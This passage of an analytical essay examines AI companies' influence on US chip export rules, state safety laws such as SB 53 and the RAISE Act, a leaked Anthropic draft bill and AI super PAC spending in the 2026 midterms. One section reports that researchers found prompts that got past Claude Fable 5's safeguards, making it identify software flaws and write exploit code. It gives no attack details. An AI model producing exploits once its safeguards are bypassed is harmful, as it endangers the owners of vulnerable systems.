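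Amazon and Microsoft together are at least as rich and well connected as Nvidia, so money alone cannot explain the result. Nvidia had the president on its side and was defending existing policy, two advantages that Baumgartner and colleagues found important in the 98 disputes they studied. But a few weeks after Congress shelved the bill, officials who had opposed it adopted one of its ideas in the January rule, as a condition for sales that Nvidia wanted.

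Proposals to track chips have produced a similar compromise. Smugglers send restricted chips to China through other countries, so in May 2025 Senator Tom Cotton proposed a Chip Security Act that would require exported chips to be able to confirm their location. Chinese regulators soon questioned Nvidia about whether its H20 chip contained hidden tracking. In August 2025 Nvidia published a statement headed "No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware." By December it had built location software that customers could choose to install. This was a voluntary version of the requirement Nvidia was fighting, much as device makers had accepted copy protection on their own terms.

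In January 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 2 for the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would let Congress block sales of advanced chips to China. Sacks opposed the bill. The committee gave more weight to security than the White House did, a split similar to the one between committees over encryption in 1997.

### Ninety-nine votes to one

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed, by a single vote, a budget bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, who had voted for the bill, said afterwards that she had not known the ban was in it. The *Financial Times* reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were urging the Senate to keep the ban. The industry was not united, however. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in the *New York Times* that the ban was "far too blunt an instrument".

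The ban's opponents included 40 state attorneys general, 17 Republican governors, child-safety groups and musicians worried about imitations of their voices. Senator Marsha Blackburn, who represents Nashville's music industry, negotiated a five-year version with exceptions for laws on child safety and voice imitation, then withdrew from the deal. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

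The margin exaggerates how weak the companies were, since the result had been in doubt a day or two earlier. Once Blackburn's deal collapsed, the ban was bound to lose and senators had no reason to defend it. Even Ted Cruz, its main sponsor, voted to remove it. The episode fits Culpepper's account of quiet politics fairly well, because the ban passed the House before many people noticed it and failed after governors and campaigners drew attention to it. But most of that attention came from organised groups and elected officials, so the episode is not evidence that ordinary voters were following the debate.

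### What California and New York cut

California adopted SB 53 in September 2025, a year after Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety plan, report serious incidents to the state and protect employees who raise concerns. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

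The enacted version of SB 53 is much weaker than its predecessor, SB 1047, but stronger than its own first draft. It lacks the duty of reasonable care and the shutdown requirement that SB 1047 contained. The first draft, from early 2025, covered only whistleblowers and a public computing centre. The bill's sponsor, Senator Wiener, added the safety plans in July, after an expert group that Newsom had appointed recommended more transparency. In September he dropped a requirement for outside audits.

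Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September. Business associations and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed it, and OpenAI had asked Newsom to accept compliance with federal or European commitments in place of state rules. Meta and OpenAI spoke favourably of the bill only after Newsom signed it.

The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes before signing it in December. The changes removed the ban on release, cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million, and brought much of the text in line with California's law. Hochul kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, compared with California's usual 15 days, and added an office to oversee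 developers. The law is due to take effect in January 2027.

OpenAI and Anthropic supported New York's final law while asking for a national one. Most of the cuts brought the law closer to what companies wanted, as the weak form predicts, although Hochul could also have copied California just to avoid conflicting rules. Both states exempted smaller developers and gave up the power to judge whether a model was safe enough to release. The lack of a shutdown duty matters most to open-weight developers, who had objected to that duty in SB 1047.

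Some companies kept pushing for a national override of such laws. Republicans failed to add one to the 2025 defence bill, and on 11 December Trump signed an executive order instead, setting up a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws and threatening to withhold some broadband money. An order cannot repeal a state law, and Hochul signed RAISE just over a week later. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a national standard that would replace state rules. Congress had not passed one by the November elections, more than a year after the 99 to 1 vote.

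### Eighteen days without Fable

Both states had let developers decide whether to release a model. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department effectively took that decision away from Anthropic. Three days earlier, the company had released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of security partners.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government barred all foreign nationals, including those on Anthropic's staff, from using the models, in a letter that gave no detailed explanation of the security concern. Because the company could not check users' nationality, it closed both models to everyone. It argued that applying the same standard across the industry would stop nearly all new releases. It also repeated its view that the government should be able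 to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law.

The concern began with Anthropic's business partner Amazon, whose researchers had found prompts that got past Fable's safeguards and made it identify software flaws and, in one case, write code to exploit a flaw. According to The Straits Times' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government's crackdown* (2026), a source told Reuters that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, was among the technology leaders who raised concerns with officials. Amazon had invested billions in Anthropic and sold its models, so it had a financial reason not to raise concerns. However, the source was anonymous, and reporting a security problem is not the same as asking for an export ban.

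Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how the dispute ended. The company tested eight older or less capable models, including two OpenAI models and China's Kimi K2.7, and all of them could produce the same exploit. It still trained a new filter, which blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also refused more harmless coding requests. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos again. On 30 June it lifted the controls, and Fable returned the next day.

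Anthropic also promised the government early access to its most advanced models, staff to help test them, computing power for joint research and prompt warnings about new ways to bypass its safeguards. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, adds that Anthropic had reasons to settle the dispute. The Pentagon had declared the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to let its models be used for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors would not have liked officials being able to switch off its best product.

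Most of the technical evidence comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in making the flaw look minor. If its tests were right, the order didn't keep a dangerous ability from anyone, and officials may have lifted it because they realised this. If the flaw was serious, the new filter better explains why they lifted it. Either way, no coalition forced the government to retreat. Anthropic got its products back by fixing the reported fault and offering more cooperation than the law required.

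OpenAI accepted limits without an order. It first released GPT-5.6 Sol only to government-approved customers at the administration's request, according to ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026). The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called the June order an escalation in the use of export controls. The order was also a warning to any developer whose relationship with the White House was no better than Anthropic's.

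### Anthropic's bill and its allies

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a draft AI safety bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. Under the draft, the government could stop a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and could take payment from the companies they tested, provided the fee did not depend on the results. They would have 72 hours to report an imminent danger. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises the terms and notes that the wording resembles California's.

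Anthropic's leaked draft bill would require officials to prove such a danger in court before blocking a model, and it would not require evaluators to have a licence (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). By Anthropic's account of the June flaw, Fable would have passed this test easily. The draft would also override some state laws, but Anthropic conceded that this part was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

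AI safety advocates, who had often sided with Anthropic, reacted angrily to its draft bill. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte (R) and Lori Trahan (D). Hashim argued that Anthropic's draft might make it legally harder to prevent a dangerous release than it already was, and that passing the draft could block stronger rules later.

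Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal lobbying, replied that the draft put ideas the company had promoted for months into legal language, and left out some things Anthropic would like to see in law. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepted that a company circulates what it thinks it can get, but objected that the draft would still become the starting point for bargaining and that its terms were bad even for a compromise.

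This dispute fits Yandle's theory of bootleggers and Baptists. Both groups wanted a federal safety law but disagreed over the details, where Yandle expected the commercial partner's interest to show. But the leak let the safety groups object before any member of Congress had introduced the text. If the draft had stayed private longer, they might have learned its terms only after lawmakers had settled them.

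### What the public wants

Surveys have found majorities for regulation, even when the question mentions that rules could slow AI development. In spring 2025 Gallup asked about 3,100 American adults to choose between keeping rules on AI safety and data security, even if AI developed more slowly, and developing AI as quickly as possible, even if that meant fewer rules. Keeping the rules was the choice of 80%, and 9% chose faster development. In 2024 the Pew Research Center asked American adults whether they worried more that the government would go too far in regulating AI or not far enough, and 58% said not far enough while 21% said too far.

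Public concern about AI was still high before the 2026 midterms. *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026) reports that more than 75% of Americans had fears or concerns about the growth of AI in a September CNN poll, and that seven in ten opposed new data centres near them. These summaries do not give the exact questions, and a question about "concerns" usually gets more agreement than one about a particular law.

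None of these polls measures whether people's support for a rule affects how they vote, and none covers licences for weights or the definition of a frontier model. A senator could learn from them that voting for AI rules was probably safe, but little about which rules to support.

### Seventy-nine million dollars

AI companies and their investors tried to influence the next Congress more directly, through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums if they act independently of candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026). Like the companies, the committees split into two camps.

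Leading the Future wanted light regulation and one national standard. Ben Horowitz and Marc Andreessen, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million. Public First wanted stronger safeguards. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Amodei gave it $1 million and that Anthropic gave millions to a related non-profit on condition that the money did not go to elections.

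The largest contest for Leading the Future and Public First was the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th district, where Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act, ran. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Sledge puts the two networks' total slightly lower, at $21.3 million, or 42% of everything they spent on primaries. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). The candidate Leading the Future opposed therefore lost, even though it spent less than Public First, but his defeat did not remove the policy it objected to. The result may have had little to do with either network, because other groups also spent heavily.

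Both networks became more cautious in the autumn. In late October, Sledge calculated that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to competitive general-election races. Leading the Future mostly backed candidates in safe seats and finished with just over $20 million unspent.

| Race | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.8 million from two super PACs for Graham (R) | Lost, 46.7% to 51.1% |
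| Montana 1st district | $590,000 from Leading the Future's network for Flint (R) | Lost, 45.7% to 51.5% |
| Florida 25th district | $260,000 from Leading the Future's network for Moskowitz (D), $857,000 from Public First's for Singer (R) | Moskowitz won, 51.5% to 46.4% |
| Nebraska, Senate | $274,000 from Public First's network for Ricketts (R) | Won, 50.3% to 43.7% |

The industry spent more supporting Darline Graham in South Carolina than on any other close general election. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, used that support against her with the nickname "Data Center Darline". Stan reports that voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures on election day. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

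Candidates' party explains much of this. Democrats won control of Congress, as Chow (2026) reports in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, and most Republicans in close races who had help from either AI network lost. Some would have lost even without that help. Data centres affect electricity bills, water and land, so a vote against one is weak evidence of support for safety rules for models.

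The cryptocurrency industry, whose tactics the AI networks copied, provides a larger sample. Its main super PAC, Fairshake, advertised 86 wins in 93 races. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that it won all 74 races for safe seats but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. About half of the $154.5 million Fairshake spent went to candidates who lost. Sherrod Brown won his Ohio Senate race even though the industry, which had claimed credit for his defeat two years earlier, spent $64 million to keep him out.

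Election results may still understate the effect of these committees' spending. White argues that much of their power comes from lawmakers' fear of them, and election results don't count the members who avoid a fight over AI because of that fear. The fear should be weaker after November. The new majority is also less friendly to the industry, at least on data centres. Newsweek scored members' views on data centres from 1 for sceptics to 5 for boosters, and Democrats in Congress averaged 1.97 against 3.64 for Republicans.

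### Splits, attention and the two claims

The table sorts the main decisions by purpose. "For" and "against" refer to the final version where a company changed its mind.

| Decision | Purpose | Companies for | Companies against | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Rule, 2025 | Security and trade | Anthropic | Nvidia, Oracle, Microsoft in part | Adopted, then reversed |
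| H20 licences, 2025 | Security and trade | Anthropic | Nvidia, AMD | Adopted, then reversed |
| GAIN AI Act, 2025 | Trade and security | Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic | Nvidia | Shelved |
| Ban on state AI laws, 2025 | Limit on safety rules | Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta | Anthropic | Shelved |
| SB 53, 2025 | Safety | Anthropic | Business associations, Andreessen Horowitz | Adopted without audits |
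| RAISE Act, 2025 | Safety | OpenAI, Anthropic | Andreessen Horowitz | Weakened, starts in 2027 |
| Order on Fable and Mythos, 2026 | Security | None openly | Anthropic | Adopted, then reversed |

The strong form of the claim fits these cases poorly. The Diffusion Rule had two opposite outcomes while companies were aligned in nearly the same way, and four of the largest technology companies could not save the ban on state AI laws. Nvidia eventually got its way on all three chip decisions in the table, which gives the strong form some support, but only after the president agreed with it. Its best chips also remained barred from China when Trump allowed sales of the H200 there.

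Industry splits gave officials more freedom. Trump could side with Nvidia over the GAIN AI Act without opposing the whole industry, and Newsom could sign SB 53 with a leading developer's endorsement. Yet officials also acted when companies were nearly united in opposition, as Biden's did on chips. A split seems to make a decision politically easier, because a politician can quote the companies on one side, but it isn't necessary. The 1998 satellite law, which the companies also opposed, lasted far longer than the reversed rules in the table because Congress had passed it as a statute. The chip rules and the June order rested on executive decisions, which the White House could undo in weeks or months.

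The weaker form of the claim holds, mostly because California and New York both cut the duties developers disliked most from their bills, despite strong public support for regulation. Companies failed to get the GAIN AI Act into law, but part of it later appeared in an agency rule.

Public attention has helped to defeat companies' proposals more often than it has produced new rules. It hurt the proposed ban on state laws once governors noticed it, and it made AI money a liability in South Carolina. Four-fifths of Americans preferred safety rules to speed in 2025, but no federal safety statute had been enacted by early December 2026. Baumgartner and colleagues would have expected this, since a distracted or divided Congress usually leaves existing policy alone. That is often enough for companies that want no federal rules, but those that want Congress to override state laws need it to act,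 and public attention makes that harder.
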